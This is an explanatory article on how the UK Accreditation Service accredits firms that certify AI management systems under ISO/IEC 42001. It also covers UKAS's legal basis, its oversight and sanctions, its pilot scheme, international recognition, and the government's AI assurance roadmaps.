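# UKAS and the accreditation of AI certification in the UK

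## What UKAS is and where its authority comes from

The United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) is the UK's national accreditation body, the only organisation the British government recognises to check whether laboratories, inspectors and certifiers are competent. It is a private, not-for-profit company based in Staines-upon-Thames, west of London. It accredits hospital pathology laboratories, asbestos surveyors, police forensic units and many of the firms that audit other companies' management. UKAS's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) gives 2,558 accredited customers and a turnover of £48.1 million for the financial year 2024–25. Since 2024 UKAS has been extending accreditation to firms that certify how companies manage artificial intelligence.

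Suppose a software company in Leeds sells a program that sorts job applications, and a hospital trust considering buying it asks for evidence that the company keeps its AI under control. The company produces a certificate of conformity with ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for AI management systems (the policies, roles, procedures and reviews by which an organisation controls its AI work). A certification body, which is a firm that audits organisations and issues certificates, signed it after auditing the company. UKAS had earlier assessed that certification body and accredited it for this kind of audit. The Department for Business and Trade (DBT) oversees UKAS on behalf of the whole government.

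*Our governance* describes UKAS's job as checking the checkers. That is accurate, and UKAS's role goes no further. Its staff may sit in while the certifier's auditors question managers in Leeds, but they are there to judge the auditors. DBT does not assess certifiers. The hospital trust is therefore relying on one firm's audit and on UKAS's opinion that the firm knows how to audit.

Accreditation and certification are easily confused, and sellers sometimes blur the two. Certification is a third party's written statement that an organisation, product or person meets a standard. Accreditation is a national body's formal recognition that an organisation is competent to carry out a specific kind of conformity assessment, the umbrella term for testing, inspection and certification. The Leeds company is certified, but only its certifier is accredited. Accreditation covers only specified activities.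 UKAS's *Certificate of Accreditation* (2026) for one laboratory attests competence "for a defined scope", which a separate schedule spells out. A firm accredited to audit quality management is not automatically accredited to audit AI management, so a careful buyer would check the schedule.

Certifying a management system is also different from certifying a product. The auditors in Leeds looked at how the company assigns responsibility, assesses risks and reviews its own work. They did not certify that the program ranks applicants fairly or accurately. A product certificate would cover the program itself. UKAS uses ISO/IEC 17021-1 to accredit bodies that certify management systems and ISO/IEC 17065 to accredit bodies that certify products.

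### The legal basis

UKAS was founded before the law that now supports it. The Department of Trade and Industry, a predecessor of DBT, created it in 1995 by merging NAMAS, which accredited laboratories, with NACCB, which accredited certification bodies. According to UKAS, its authority at first came from a memorandum of understanding with that department. The EU then adopted Regulation 765/2008, which required every member state to have a single national accreditation body, and the *Accreditation Regulations 2009*, in force from 1 January 2010, appointed UKAS to that role.

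Regulation 765/2008 has existed in two versions since Brexit. Great Britain has an amended domestic text, while the EU's text still applies in Northern Ireland under the Windsor Framework, the agreement on the region's trading rules. The two define accreditation slightly differently. British law treats it as recognition of competence, but the version for Northern Ireland ties it to "harmonised standards", which are European standards written to support EU law. UKAS holds the appointment under both, so a certifier with clients in Leeds and Belfast deals with one accreditor. The law also covers accreditation that firms seek voluntarily, as certifiers of AI management systems do.

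*Chapter II Accreditation* of the British text requires UKAS to operate on a not-for-profit basis. UKAS may not sell consultancy, offer any service that the bodies it accredits offer, or own shares in one of them. The people who decide on an accreditation must be different from those who carried out the assessment. If the Secretary of State considers that UKAS is not performing its functions properly, ministers can make regulations that end its appointment and give the role to another body.

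The *Memorandum of Understanding* (2023) between the Department for Business and Trade (DBT) and UKAS sets out much of their working relationship. Both sides signed it on 14 September 2023. Under its own terms, it is not legally binding, and either side can end it on 12 months' notice. A separate, binding agreement governs UKAS's use of the Crown symbol. DBT owns the accreditation symbols and licenses them to UKAS, which sub-licenses them to the bodies it accredits.

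An appendix to the memorandum lists the standards UKAS may accredit against. UKAS undertakes to keep to this list, which can be changed only with both parties' written agreement. The Department for Business and Trade's *MoU between DBT and UKAS* (2023) page records one change since the memorandum was signed. On 28 July 2026, DBT removed a standard for medical imaging services after a licence agreement ended, leaving the rest of the text unchanged. UKAS can no longer accredit against that standard.

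The relevant entry for AI is ISO/IEC 17021-1, which was on the list in September 2023, before ISO/IEC 42001 came out. It covers management-system certification in general, with a footnote referring to UKAS's website for the list of specific standards. UKAS could therefore add AI management systems without a new law or an amendment to the memorandum, though it still had to work out how to assess the certifiers, which it did through a pilot. UKAS is now taking the same route with ISO 53001, a management-system standard for the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. It announced on its news page in October 2026 that development was starting under ISO/IEC 17021-1. Biobanks, by contrast, have their own row in the appendix.

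This arrangement is quick, and it keeps ministers out of technical decisions. It also means that the government never had to decide formally whether auditing a company's management is a good way to check its AI. DBT probably knew about the plans, since the memorandum commits both sides to discuss significant new initiatives openly, but discussion is a weaker check than requiring formal approval.

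### Money and oversight

UKAS relies on fees, which the *Accreditation Regulations 2009* cap at the cost of the work plus a "fair and reasonable" amount towards other spending. It is not-for-profit but can still make a surplus, and its operating profit in 2024–25 was £2.4 million. Under the memorandum, the Secretary of State will also consider requests for public money to help set up new services, which could include one for AI, if government policy requires them and it would be unreasonable to expect UKAS to cover the cost.

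The Leeds company pays its certifier, and the certifier pays UKAS. Each examiner is therefore paid by the party it examines, which is an obvious weakness. UKAS's monopoly partly contains this weakness at the upper level, because a British certifier that finds UKAS too strict has no more lenient British rival to apply to. But a certifier stuck in a slow queue has nowhere else to apply either, and on this point the memorandum contains only a general promise of "timely access".

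Each year DBT ministers set priorities for UKAS. The minister meets UKAS's chair and chief executive every six months, and officials from the Office for Product Safety and Standards, which is part of DBT, meet the company quarterly to discuss progress, complaints and other business. DBT is also a member of UKAS, has a seat on its policy advisory council, and may hire an outside organisation to review UKAS's performance.

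Other accreditation bodies provide a more technical check through peer evaluation, which the European Union's (2021) text of Regulation 765/2008 defines as the assessment of one national accreditation body by others. European co-operation for Accreditation (EA), the association of European national bodies, evaluates UKAS. Brexit nearly ended this arrangement. UKAS's *UK accreditation post EU-exit* recounts that UKAS no longer met EA's membership rules and that EA rewrote them so that it could stay. EA last evaluated UKAS in November 2024, and UKAS kept its place in the European recognition agreement. British law requires a public report on such an evaluation at least every five years. The evaluators know the work well, but they belong to the same profession and share its assumptions about what accreditation can do.

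A certifier can appeal against a UKAS decision. UKAS first reconsiders the decision. If the certifier is still unhappy, it can ask for a panel of three people who are neither employees nor directors of UKAS, one of whom may be a government official. The panel can only make a recommendation, and under the *Accreditation Regulations 2009* UKAS's chief executive makes the final decision.

### What is voluntary

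No general rule requires the Leeds company to hold a certificate or its certifier to be accredited. An unaccredited firm can audit the company against ISO/IEC 42001 and sell it a certificate that looks much the same. The Department for Business and Trade's *Conformity assessment and accreditation policy in the UK* (2023) seems to contradict this, since it states that bodies operating for the UK market "must be accredited by UKAS". But the same document only recommends that businesses use accredited services, which would make little sense if unaccredited ones were unlawful. The department's newer guidance, *Accreditation*, last updated in March 2026, states more clearly that an organisation that wants accreditation must get it from UKAS.

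An unaccredited certification firm can operate as long as it makes no false claims. A firm that falsely suggests it is accredited in the legal sense may be committing an offence under the Business Protection from Misleading Marketing Regulations 2008, and a company needs ministerial approval to put the word "accredited" in its name. The Department for Business and Trade acknowledges that certification bodies are worried about the growing number of unaccredited competitors, and responds by referring misleading claims to trading standards officers.

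The government binds itself more tightly than it binds business. In the memorandum, it undertakes to specify UKAS-accredited bodies wherever legislation or official guidance requires testing, inspection or certification of a kind that accreditation covers. If Parliament required sellers of recruitment software to hold ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, this undertaking would in effect shut unaccredited certifiers out of that market. For now, the hospital trust has only a recommendation, which it can ignore.

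### Sanctions

UKAS has a legal duty to restrict, suspend or withdraw a certifier's accreditation when the certifier is no longer competent or has seriously breached its obligations. *Sanctions*, UKAS's guidance for customers, sets out how this works. A suspension normally lasts up to three months, and in exceptional cases up to nine. UKAS can impose one, a certifier can ask for one (after losing key staff, for instance), and unpaid fees can lead to one. Withdrawal generally follows when a suspended certifier fails to fix its problems, or when a certifier's senior managers have lacked integrity. To regain accreditation, the certifier must apply again and go through a full reassessment. Either sanction can cover all of a certifier's accredited work or only part of it. UKAS cannot use these sanctions to fine a certifier or close it down, so a certifier that loses its accreditation can still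 sell unaccredited certificates.

If UKAS suspended the Leeds company's certifier, the company's certificate would stay in force unless it turned out that the certifier had issued it wrongly. But if an annual audit fell due during the suspension, the certifier might be unable to maintain the certificate. The company might also never learn from UKAS why it had suspended the certifier, because confidentiality agreements prevent UKAS from publishing its reasons. The argument for these agreements is that people speak more openly to assessors who will not repeat what they hear.

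Full sanctions are rare. The quarterly counts in UKAS's *Sanctions* summary add up to 21 imposed total suspensions and 25 total withdrawals in 2025, among some 2,500 customers. In the first nine months of 2026 there were 35 suspensions and 12 withdrawals. Of those 35 suspensions, 16 were of medical laboratories and five were of certification bodies. The low numbers could mean that accredited bodies are mostly sound or that UKAS is reluctant to act, and the counts alone are not enough to tell which.

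A UKAS suspension can last weeks or many months, as two cases from 2026 show. TWI Certification, which certifies people's skills, announced in CSWIP's *Temporary Suspension of ISO / IEC 17024 UKAS Accreditation* (2026) on 10 July that UKAS had suspended it. It had its accreditation back on 21 August, according to CSWIP's *Important* (2026) notice. On 26 February, UKAS suspended all the accreditations held by the British Board of Agrément, a large certifier of construction products, including its accreditation for management-system certification. That suspension was still in place eight months later, according to UKAS's *Organisations under sanction* (2026). The board does not attribute any of this to its technical competence, and Building Engineer's *UK accreditation body suspends BBA status following corporate changes* links the suspension to a corporate restructuring. In a statement quoted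 by the roofing trade body NFRC (2026), UKAS replied in general terms that it does not suspend anyone for minor administrative reasons.

### BSI, NPL and the AI Standards Hub

In Britain, writing standards is the job of the British Standards Institution (BSI), not UKAS. As the national standards body, BSI represents the UK in international standards work and publishes the results as British standards. It is also one of the world's largest certification firms, and in November 2025 it announced the first UKAS accreditation for certifying AI management systems. The Leeds company could therefore buy a copy of ISO/IEC 42001 from BSI and also pay BSI to audit it against the standard.

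Several things keep BSI's standards work separate from its certification business. BSI's staff run the standards process, but committees of outside experts do the drafting, and ISO/IEC 42001 came from an international committee on which BSI is one national member among many. The certification business is a separate company within the group. UKAS assesses the impartiality of that company and its competitors under ISO/IEC 17021-1, which also forbids certifiers to sell management-system consultancy. Sims reports in *BSI and UK Government agree on updated Memorandum of Understanding* that BSI's position as national standards body has no statutory backing and rests on a memorandum of understanding.

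The concern is that BSI gains when a new standard is one that companies can pay to have audited, since certification has brought in most of its revenue. The Department for Business and Trade has a principle that demand from the market or the public interest should drive conformity assessment schemes, "rather than those with a commercial interest in conformity assessment". Any certifier with the same accreditation has the same standing as BSI, but buyers may assume that the publisher's own auditors read the standard with special authority. Nothing here suggests that BSI bent ISO/IEC 42001 to suit its auditors, which would have required the agreement of many other countries. Still, the law forbids UKAS to compete with the bodies it accredits, and BSI is under no such ban on certifying against the standards it publishes.

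The National Physical Laboratory (NPL) in Teddington is the UK's national measurement institute. It maintains the reference measurements to which other laboratories trace their own, so that a kilogram or a volt is the same everywhere. An audit of the Leeds company's policies makes little use of these measurements, but a test of whether its program treats applicants equally would need something similar: an agreed quantity, a method for measuring it, and a way to compare results between laboratories. These are still being developed for most of the properties that people care about in AI.

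The AI Standards Hub, which the Alan Turing Institute launched with BSI and NPL in 2022, keeps a searchable database of AI standards, trains people to use them and helps British companies, researchers and civil society groups take part in drafting them. It doesn't certify or accredit anyone, so the Leeds company might go there to find out which standards apply to its program but would have to go elsewhere for a certificate.

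## How UKAS accredits the certifiers of AI management systems

An accredited certificate for AI management depends on three standards. The Leeds company has to meet ISO/IEC 42001, and its certifier has to meet ISO/IEC 17021-1 and that standard's 2025 supplement for AI, ISO/IEC 42006.

### What the company has to do

The company first decides what its management system will cover. It could include the whole business or only the team behind the recruitment program, and the certificate covers only what the company includes. Senior managers then adopt an AI policy, set objectives and make named people responsible for meeting them.

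The company then carries out a risk assessment, in which it works out what could go wrong with its AI and how it will deal with each risk. It also carries out an impact assessment, which considers the consequences for people outside the company, such as an applicant whom the program ranks low because of a career break. An annex to the standard lists controls in areas such as data quality, record-keeping and suppliers. The company compares its own controls with that list and writes a statement of applicability, which records the controls it uses and its reasons for leaving others out.

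After that, the company has to run internal audits at planned intervals, and its top managers have to review the results and decide what to change. UKAS's *Artificial Intelligence Management Systems (AIMS)* lists performance evaluation and continual improvement among the standard's main areas, alongside leadership, risk management and operational controls.

ISO/IEC 42001 sets no maximum error rate or fairness test that an AI system must pass. The company writes its own objectives, and the auditors check whether it meets them. They must also check that the risk assessment reflects what the company does, so the company can't ignore the risks of its main product. But it can still set modest objectives, which are easier to meet.

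### What the certifier has to do

NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist from one of India's accreditation bodies, sets out the clauses that certifiers must satisfy, many of which concern independence. ISO/IEC 17021-1 bans certifiers from consultancy and from carrying out internal audits for the companies they certify. If a related firm has advised a client, the recognised remedy is for the certifier to wait two years before certifying that client. Auditors may point out a weakness but may not recommend a specific fix, and the people who decide on the certificate must not have carried out the audit.

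ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, tightens these rules (ISO, 2025). A certifier cannot advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on information security, data protection or risk management either. It may hire individual outside auditors, but it cannot outsource certification work to another firm. It also needs insurance or similar cover in proportion to its clients' turnover.

Checking can still be hard to separate from advising. LRQA, a large British certifier, advertises training, gap analysis and certification for ISO/IEC 42001 together. The rules allow public training courses that stick to generic information, and a preliminary visit solely to settle the audit's scope and see whether the client is ready. They forbid company-specific advice. A gap analysis could be allowed or forbidden, depending on what the client receives, and UKAS's assessors are there to look into such questions.

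ISO/IEC 42006 sets its most specific requirements for auditors. Each auditor needs at least four years' full-time work in information technology or data protection, at least one year of work related to AI, and 24 hours of relevant training. Each must also have spent ten days auditing management systems, or completed three full audits of them, in the past five years. The team as a whole must know about machine learning, bias, data quality, AI law and the client's line of business. Its leader needs experience from three earlier ISO/IEC 42001 audits, but audits against the information-security standard ISO/IEC 27001 count instead for up to two years after the year of publication. Without this exception, very few people could have led the first audits.

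One year of AI work is little experience for judging whether a company understands how its model fails. The requirement makes more sense for an audit of procedures, where experience of how organisations hide or overlook problems may matter more than technical experience. The team can also bring in technical experts, who advise the auditors but are not allowed to act as auditors.

The auditors may never see the AI system's source code. Before the audit, the certifier asks the client whether it will withhold any confidential material, such as source code or raw data. The certifier then decides whether it can do an adequate audit without that material. If it can't, it must not go ahead until the client grants access.

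### An audit in days and months

Suppose 40 people at the Leeds company work on its AI, counting part-timers by their hours. *Calculating Headcount for ISO/IEC 42001 Audits*, a guide from the certification firm Sensiba, reproduces the audit times in ISO/IEC 42006. For a company of that size that designs, builds and deploys its own AI product, the initial audit takes 8.5 auditor days, compared with 6 for a company that only uses AI and 11.5 for one with several roles. An auditor day is one auditor's work for one day, so a team of two would need a little over four working days for the 8.5-day audit, including time to write the report. The certifier can adjust this starting figure to the circumstances. With 160 people it would be 13 days, about 50% more audit time for four times the staff.

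In stage 1 the auditors mainly read documents: the company's AI policy, risk assessment and statement of applicability. They then judge whether the company is ready for stage 2, in which they use interviews, observation and records to find out whether staff follow the procedures. They work from samples, so an auditor might pick three recent updates to the recruitment program and ask to see the impact assessment for each. The final report must carry a disclaimer that the audit is based on sampling, and ISO/IEC 17021-1 includes a note that such an audit is not a check of legal compliance.

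If the company had skipped the impact assessment for all three updates, the auditors would probably record a major nonconformity, meaning a serious failure to meet the standard. The certifier would then have six months from the last day of stage 2 to verify that the company had fixed the problem. If it missed that deadline, it would have to repeat stage 2 before recommending a certificate. For a minor nonconformity, the certifier would only have to accept the company's plan for fixing it.

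If the certifier grants the certificate in June 2027, the first surveillance audit is due by June 2028 and the second in 2029, and the company must pass a recertification audit before the certificate expires in June 2030. Surveillance audits need not cover the whole system, but each must cover internal audits, management reviews, complaints and earlier nonconformities. Between visits, the company must report major changes to its management system without delay, and the certifier can visit at short notice to investigate a complaint. A recruitment program could go through several versions between annual visits, so the certifier relies heavily on what the company chooses to report.

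In a witnessed assessment, UKAS's assessors sit in on an audit like this one. Certifiers must require their clients to accept the observers. UKAS also examines the certifier's procedures and records, but a witnessed assessment is its best chance to see whether an auditor notices that the third impact assessment is missing.

### The pilot

ISO/IEC 42001 came out on 18 December 2023, and early in 2024 UKAS invited certifiers to say by 31 March whether they wanted accreditation for it. UKAS also asked how many clients they had, how many unaccredited certificates they had already issued, and when the clients would be ready for audit.

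Reports differ on how many firms applied. *UKAS advances AI certification accreditation*, a notice from BMTA, a trade association for testing and measurement, gives six. UKAS's *Pilot accreditation update* uses very similar wording but gives eight, so two more firms probably applied after the first count. UKAS was then still working out what its assessors needed to know and talking to accreditation bodies in other countries to keep their approaches consistent. It planned to begin assessments in autumn 2024.

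That was well before ISO/IEC 42006 was finalised. UKAS's *Artificial Intelligence* explains that the new standard would help accreditation bodies judge certifiers' technical competence consistently. For the first part of the pilot, UKAS had to use ISO/IEC 17021-1, its own criteria and drafts of the new standard.

UKAS's *Second call for expression of interest* set a deadline of 30 June 2025 and contained much the same questions as before. By September, UKAS had set up a technical advisory committee, hired specialists under contract and begun witnessed assessments in the UK, the USA, China and India. A first group of seven certifiers was nearing completion: Alcumus ISOQAR, BSI, Intertek, LRQA, NQA, Schellman and TÜV UK. Another twelve organisations had applications under way. One of the original eight applicants had presumably withdrawn or moved to the later group.

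BSI finished first, announcing its accreditation on 17 November 2025, about twenty months after the deadline for the first call. UKAS said it based the decision on a detailed assessment during and after the pilot. TÜV NORD, the German parent of TÜV UK, received its certificate from a UKAS director at a ceremony in Essen on 30 January 2026. Manufacturing Chemist's *ISOQAR among first UK bodies to gain UKAS accreditation* (2026) reported ISOQAR's accreditation on 9 March. LRQA has also announced its accreditation, and NQA's UKAS schedule of 30 October 2026 includes ISO/IEC 42001.

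At least five of the first seven firms are therefore now accredited. The full number may be higher, because UKAS doesn't give a total in its announcements and directs buyers to its online directory. It has closed the pilot and passed new applications to its ordinary operations team. UKAS calls the pilot a success, but its announcements include no findings from the witnessed audits and no count of applicants who fell short, so it's hard to tell from them how demanding the process was.

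The resulting accreditations are broad. In UKAS's *Schedule of Accreditation* (2026) for BSI, the entry for quality management lists dozens of industries and excludes nuclear power generation. The entry for AI lists only four roles that a client might have: developer, provider, user and producer. UKAS gives TÜV UK the same four roles, although TÜV UK's accreditation for quality management does not cover health and social work. TÜV UK could apparently issue an accredited AI certificate to a maker of diagnostic software but not an accredited quality certificate to a hospital. ISO/IEC 42006 does require auditors to know the client's sector, so the certifier has to decide for itself whether its auditors are competent for a job, and a buyer can't learn from the schedule which jobs those are.

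UKAS has since begun to accredit the certification of individuals. On 18 August 2026 it accredited PECB, a training and certification company, to certify people as lead auditors and lead implementers for ISO/IEC 42001 (PECB, 2026). This may help certifiers find staff, but a certified auditor must still work for an accredited firm to issue an accredited certificate to a company.

### DSIT's part

UKAS consistently describes the pilot as its own project. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) also treats the pilot as UKAS's in its AI assurance roadmap, published in September 2025, about eighteen months after the first call. In an announcement that month, UKAS called its work "aligned" with the roadmap, which is a much weaker claim than saying that DSIT ran or commissioned it.

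The pilot's known funding came from the certifiers. UKAS told them in its first call that they would pay a development fee on top of the normal assessment fees. There is no public evidence that DSIT helped run or fund the pilot. Officials may well have helped informally, but the project looks like UKAS's usual way of entering a new market.

In July 2026 the UK government announced in *Machinery of Government changes* that it was breaking up DSIT and moving its functions to other departments, with AI strategy and the AI Security Institute going to the Cabinet Office. It also renamed DBT the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST), so BIST now oversees UKAS.

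### Recognition abroad

International recognition agreements are meant to help buyers abroad who have never heard of UKAS. Accreditation bodies that pass peer evaluation agree to treat each other's accreditations as equivalent to their own. There were two worldwide associations for this purpose until they merged into Global Accreditation Cooperation on 1 January 2026. The International Accreditation Forum (IAF) was mainly for bodies that accredit certifiers, and the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC) was mainly for those that accredit laboratories and inspectors.

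PECB's announcement describes certificates from UKAS-accredited bodies as internationally recognised through the new association's arrangement. It is less clear how far this applies to AI certificates. IAF's agreement had a main scope for management-system certification under ISO/IEC 17021-1 and narrower sub-scopes for particular standards, such as ISO 9001 for quality management. A sub-scope shows that other accreditation bodies accept an accreditor's work on that standard. PECB's general wording doesn't establish that ISO/IEC 42001 has one. A company that needs its AI certificate recognised abroad should check the association's current list of scopes before paying for an audit.

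Accreditation bodies are also trying to interpret the new rules consistently. In 2024, UKAS helped found the AIQI Consortium, which works on accreditation and standards for AI. UKAS hosts the consortium's free *ISO/IEC 42006 Course*. The Dutch accreditation body, Raad voor Accreditatie (RvA), and its Australian, Canadian and Israeli counterparts reviewed the course material.

Large certifiers nevertheless hold more than one accreditation. TÜV NORD is accredited by both UKAS and RvA. BSI is too, and in March 2026 it added a third accreditation from the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB) in the United States, which BSI (2026) expected to give the American market confidence. The extra accreditations would be a waste of money if mutual recognition worked perfectly, so presumably some customers still want accreditation from a body they know.

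BSI (2025) announced that it was the first certification body in the world accredited by UKAS. This is true only for ISO/IEC 42001, since UKAS has accredited certifiers for decades. Nor was BSI the first firm to be accredited for that standard. Intertek (2025) announced accreditation for it on 30 July 2025 from JAS-ANZ, the joint body for Australia and New Zealand. ANAB had started even earlier. When the AI developer Anthropic announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in January 2025, it named Schellman as the certifier and ANAB as Schellman's accreditor. In March 2026, BSI made the narrower claim that it was the first to hold accreditations from ANAB, UKAS and RvA together.

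UKAS was thus at least ten months behind ANAB. It was also behind RvA, at least in BSI's case, because BSI already had its Dutch accreditation when it received the British one. UKAS has accredited at least five firms, and these announcements show at least two each for ANAB and RvA, but these counts are minimums and can't be used to rank the three. One advantage of the delay was that UKAS could finish its pilot using the published ISO/IEC 42006, whereas ANAB accredited Schellman before the standard came out.

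Certifiers' ability to choose among accreditors also weakens the safeguard that UKAS's monopoly provides in the UK. A multinational group can get accredited through one of its companies abroad and sell the resulting certificates in many countries. Intertek already had JAS-ANZ accreditation while its British company was still going through UKAS's pilot. Nothing suggests that JAS-ANZ was more lenient. But when certificates can be sold across borders this easily, UKAS's monopoly can't keep standards up by itself, and much depends on how strictly accreditation bodies evaluate one another.

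### Why UKAS accreditation does not make a notified body

The EU's AI Act requires some high-risk AI systems to be assessed by a notified body, an organisation that an EU member state has designated for the purpose. UKAS accreditation doesn't give a certifier this status, because only a member state's authorities can designate a notified body. The body must also be established under the law of a member state, unless the EU has a suitable agreement with another country.

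A notified body checks a particular AI system's technical documentation and its maker's quality management against the Act, whereas an ISO/IEC 42001 audit covers only the organisation's management. ISO/IEC 42006 requires every certificate to state that it does not authorise the labelling of products, so the Leeds company could not use its certificate to justify putting the EU's CE mark on its program. The company probably wouldn't need a notified body, because the Act treats recruitment software as high-risk but generally lets the provider do the assessment itself.

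The UKAS schedules for BSI and TÜV UK can be confusing because both include accreditation for "Notified Body Activity", which is left over from the special arrangements for Northern Ireland. TÜV UK's entry covers pressure equipment for the Northern Irish market and is unrelated to AI.

BSI is separately seeking notified-body status under the EU AI Act. In November 2025 it reported that it was being evaluated for accreditation and designation, so that it could offer clients an ISO/IEC 42001 audit and the EU assessment together. It didn't name the country, but the Netherlands is the most likely, since BSI has an office in Amsterdam and already holds accreditation from RvA.

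## Accreditation in the government's plans for AI assurance

While UKAS was building its AI scheme, the government was planning for a much wider market in AI assurance, its term for measuring, evaluating and communicating how trustworthy an AI system is. That market includes the Leeds company's certificate, as well as bias tests, software that monitors a system in use, and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. The government has published three plans for this market since 2021, and accreditation appears in them mostly as a later step.

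### The first two plans

The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), then the government's advisory body on data and AI, published *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* in December 2021. It came soon after the National AI Strategy, in which the government had championed assurance, according to *AI assurance symposium* by techUK, the trade association for British technology companies. CDEI looked to older fields such as financial audit, where outsiders check claims that investors can't easily check themselves. It wanted AI to have common standards and an accountable assurance profession, and discussed accreditation as one of several ways to get there.

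*From Roadmap to Reality* (2022), a government blog post published a year later, placed this work within "light-touch and pro-innovation governance". This approach appeals to ministers because the state can employ fewer inspectors if private firms do more of the checking, but it also leaves companies free to skip the checks.

DSIT, which took over CDEI's work, published the second plan, *Assuring a responsible future for AI*, in November 2024. According to a summary carried by Publicnow, DSIT thought suppliers were being held back by, among other things, poor access to information about models, too few independent suppliers compared with AI developers, and a lack of "quality infrastructure" for judging assurance tools. Quality infrastructure normally means standards, measurement, testing and accreditation, so DSIT had noticed the gap that UKAS might fill. Its remedies were an online information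 platform, a toolkit for small firms, joint research with the government's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) and another roadmap.

In its 2024 plan, DSIT estimated that 524 firms were supplying AI assurance in the UK, employing about 12,500 people and producing £1.01 billion of gross value added (the value of what firms produce minus what they buy in to produce it), or about £1.9 million per firm. Official statistics don't treat AI assurance as an industry, so any estimate depends on which firms are included and how much of their work is counted. DSIT counted broadly, including AI developers that supply assurance alongside their other products. Its 2025 roadmap also gives a figure of 161 "UK-based assurance firms". The roadmap doesn't explain the difference, but the smaller figure presumably comes from a narrower definition.

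The forecasts vary even more. When DSIT published the 2024 plan, it announced that the market could grow sixfold, to about £6.5 billion, by 2035. Ministers now use a figure of £18.8 billion, which would require growth of about 30% a year for eleven years. That figure applies only if "barriers to widespread AI adoption are addressed", so it is largely a forecast of how much AI British companies will use, rather than of demand for accredited certificates, which are an unknown and probably small part of the total.

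### Three ways to raise quality

DSIT set out its reasoning on accreditation in the third plan, the *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, published on 3 September 2025. It was concerned that buyers couldn't tell good assurance from bad. Some certificates of competence in AI assurance existed, but their quality was hard to judge and none came from a UKAS-accredited organisation. DSIT also cited a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that as many as 38% of AI governance tools might use metrics that could cause harm.

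DSIT considered three remedies. The government could support certifying or registering individual practitioners, which DSIT called professionalisation. It could encourage certification of the processes that assurance firms use, such as a bias audit, or it could rely on accrediting the firms themselves. DSIT excluded certification of AI products, so the hospital trust could not have used any of the three to establish whether the recruitment program was fair.

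Professionalisation would let a firm show that its staff had the right skills, and would give people a clearer way into the work. DSIT pointed to demand from BCS, the professional body for IT, which had called for a register of AI assurance practitioners. It also had a model in the UK Cyber Security Council, which sets professional standards for cybersecurity. But DSIT acknowledged that professional certification depends on training courses and qualifications, which were patchy for AI assurance. It was also unclear where the new profession would end and data science or cybersecurity would begin. DSIT thought it might be premature to set up a regulated professional body straight away.

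DSIT's example of process certification was a BSI service that tests algorithms and datasets using an international standard on measuring bias. If two firms held a certificate for the same bias-testing process, the Leeds company would know roughly what it was buying from either, and foreign customers might recognise the certificate too. But certification could be slow and expensive. DSIT cited a survey about the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products, in which approval took six months to a year on average and the cost had put many firms off. Assurance firms also tailor their work to each client and combine methods in different ways. And a certificate could suggest that experts agreed on the right method when they didn't, or make a firm reluctant to switch to a better one.

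Accreditation would give firms a mark of credibility, make them easier to find through UKAS's CertCheck service and help them sell abroad. DSIT's main objection was that assurance firms do such different kinds of work. UKAS needs a published standard that sets out what competent work looks like. It has one for auditors of AI management systems, but a red-teaming firm and a firm that reviews training data have little in common for an assessor to check. UKAS could in principle accredit either firm as a testing laboratory, under ISO/IEC 17025, if the firm had an agreed and validated test to perform. There were few such tests, and DSIT expected the shortage of standards to limit what accreditation could do in the near term.

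DSIT therefore suggested that "accredited management system certification" might be the most feasible way to improve assurance firms for now. As DSIT describes it, an accredited certifier would check the assurance firm's management system. That might show that a red-teaming firm kept good records and handled complaints properly, but it would reveal little about how well the firm attacked models. A little confusingly, DSIT then cited UKAS's ISO/IEC 42001 pilot as an example of progress, although the pilot concerned accrediting the firms that audit AI companies. DSIT described the scope of such efforts as "limited".

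### Why professionalisation came first

DSIT concluded that the market was "not yet mature enough" for process certification or accreditation to achieve their full benefits, and that professionalisation had the greatest potential in the near term. Its reasons for treating them so differently are not entirely convincing, because the market's immaturity is an obstacle to professionalisation too. A speaker quoted in *Where are we now with AI assurance*, an article from the accountants' professional body ICAEW, had raised this problem a few months earlier, asking "what are we even measuring people against?"

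The best argument for DSIT's sequence is that a committee can write a code of ethics and a list of skills in a year, while an international technical standard often takes several. Knowledge of statistics, law and auditing also stays useful when testing methods change. DSIT saw AI auditing as a sensible starting point for professional certification because it was more mature than the rest of the market. This approach can't supply the missing tests, so two well-qualified auditors who measure fairness differently may still reach opposite conclusions about the same program.

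UKAS still has a role if professionalisation comes first, because it also accredits bodies that certify people. DSIT noted that the government could require providers of professional certification schemes to be accredited. An early example is PECB, which UKAS accredited in August 2026 to certify ISO/IEC 42001 auditors. UKAS accredited PECB, BSI and the other certifiers after DSIT made its judgement, so DSIT's remark about the lack of UKAS-accredited certificates is now out of date. Its larger complaint about the shortage of standards still applies, since all of these accreditations concern the same standard.

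In September 2025, soon after the roadmap came out, UKAS announced that it "plays a vital role in implementing" it. DSIT had given UKAS no such role. DSIT's statement to Parliament, *Roadmap to trusted third-party AI assurance* (2025), lists three commitments, none of which is accreditation: a consortium to work towards a profession, a skills framework and an innovation fund. UKAS's pilot also predated the roadmap, so it can't have been set up to implement it. The claim is fairer if UKAS meant only that accredited certification serves the same broad aim of a trustworthy market. UKAS also said it was contributing to professionalisation and skills, and DSIT did want bodies like UKAS in the consortium.

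### The consortium

The government launched the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium in June 2026, nine months after promising it. The consortium has an initial term of one year. BCS leads it, and Emma McGuigan, a BCS fellow, chairs it. BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI* lists UKAS as a founding member, alongside BSI, NPL, the Chartered Quality Institute, the Ada Lovelace Institute and two independent experts. techUK runs a separate advisory group for industry.

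UKAS's chief executive, Matt Gantley, said it would help shape "approaches to standards, competencies and international interoperability". That gives UKAS a say in what the profession looks like, though an accreditation scheme isn't among the consortium's first-year tasks. According to BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly*, the consortium has five:

- a framework of the skills that practitioners need
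- a voluntary code of ethics, with a process for registering people who sign up to it
- requirements for the information that clients should give assurance firms
- recommendations on data standards and on fitting in with other countries' rules
- a longer-term plan for the profession, including whether to certify people or register them

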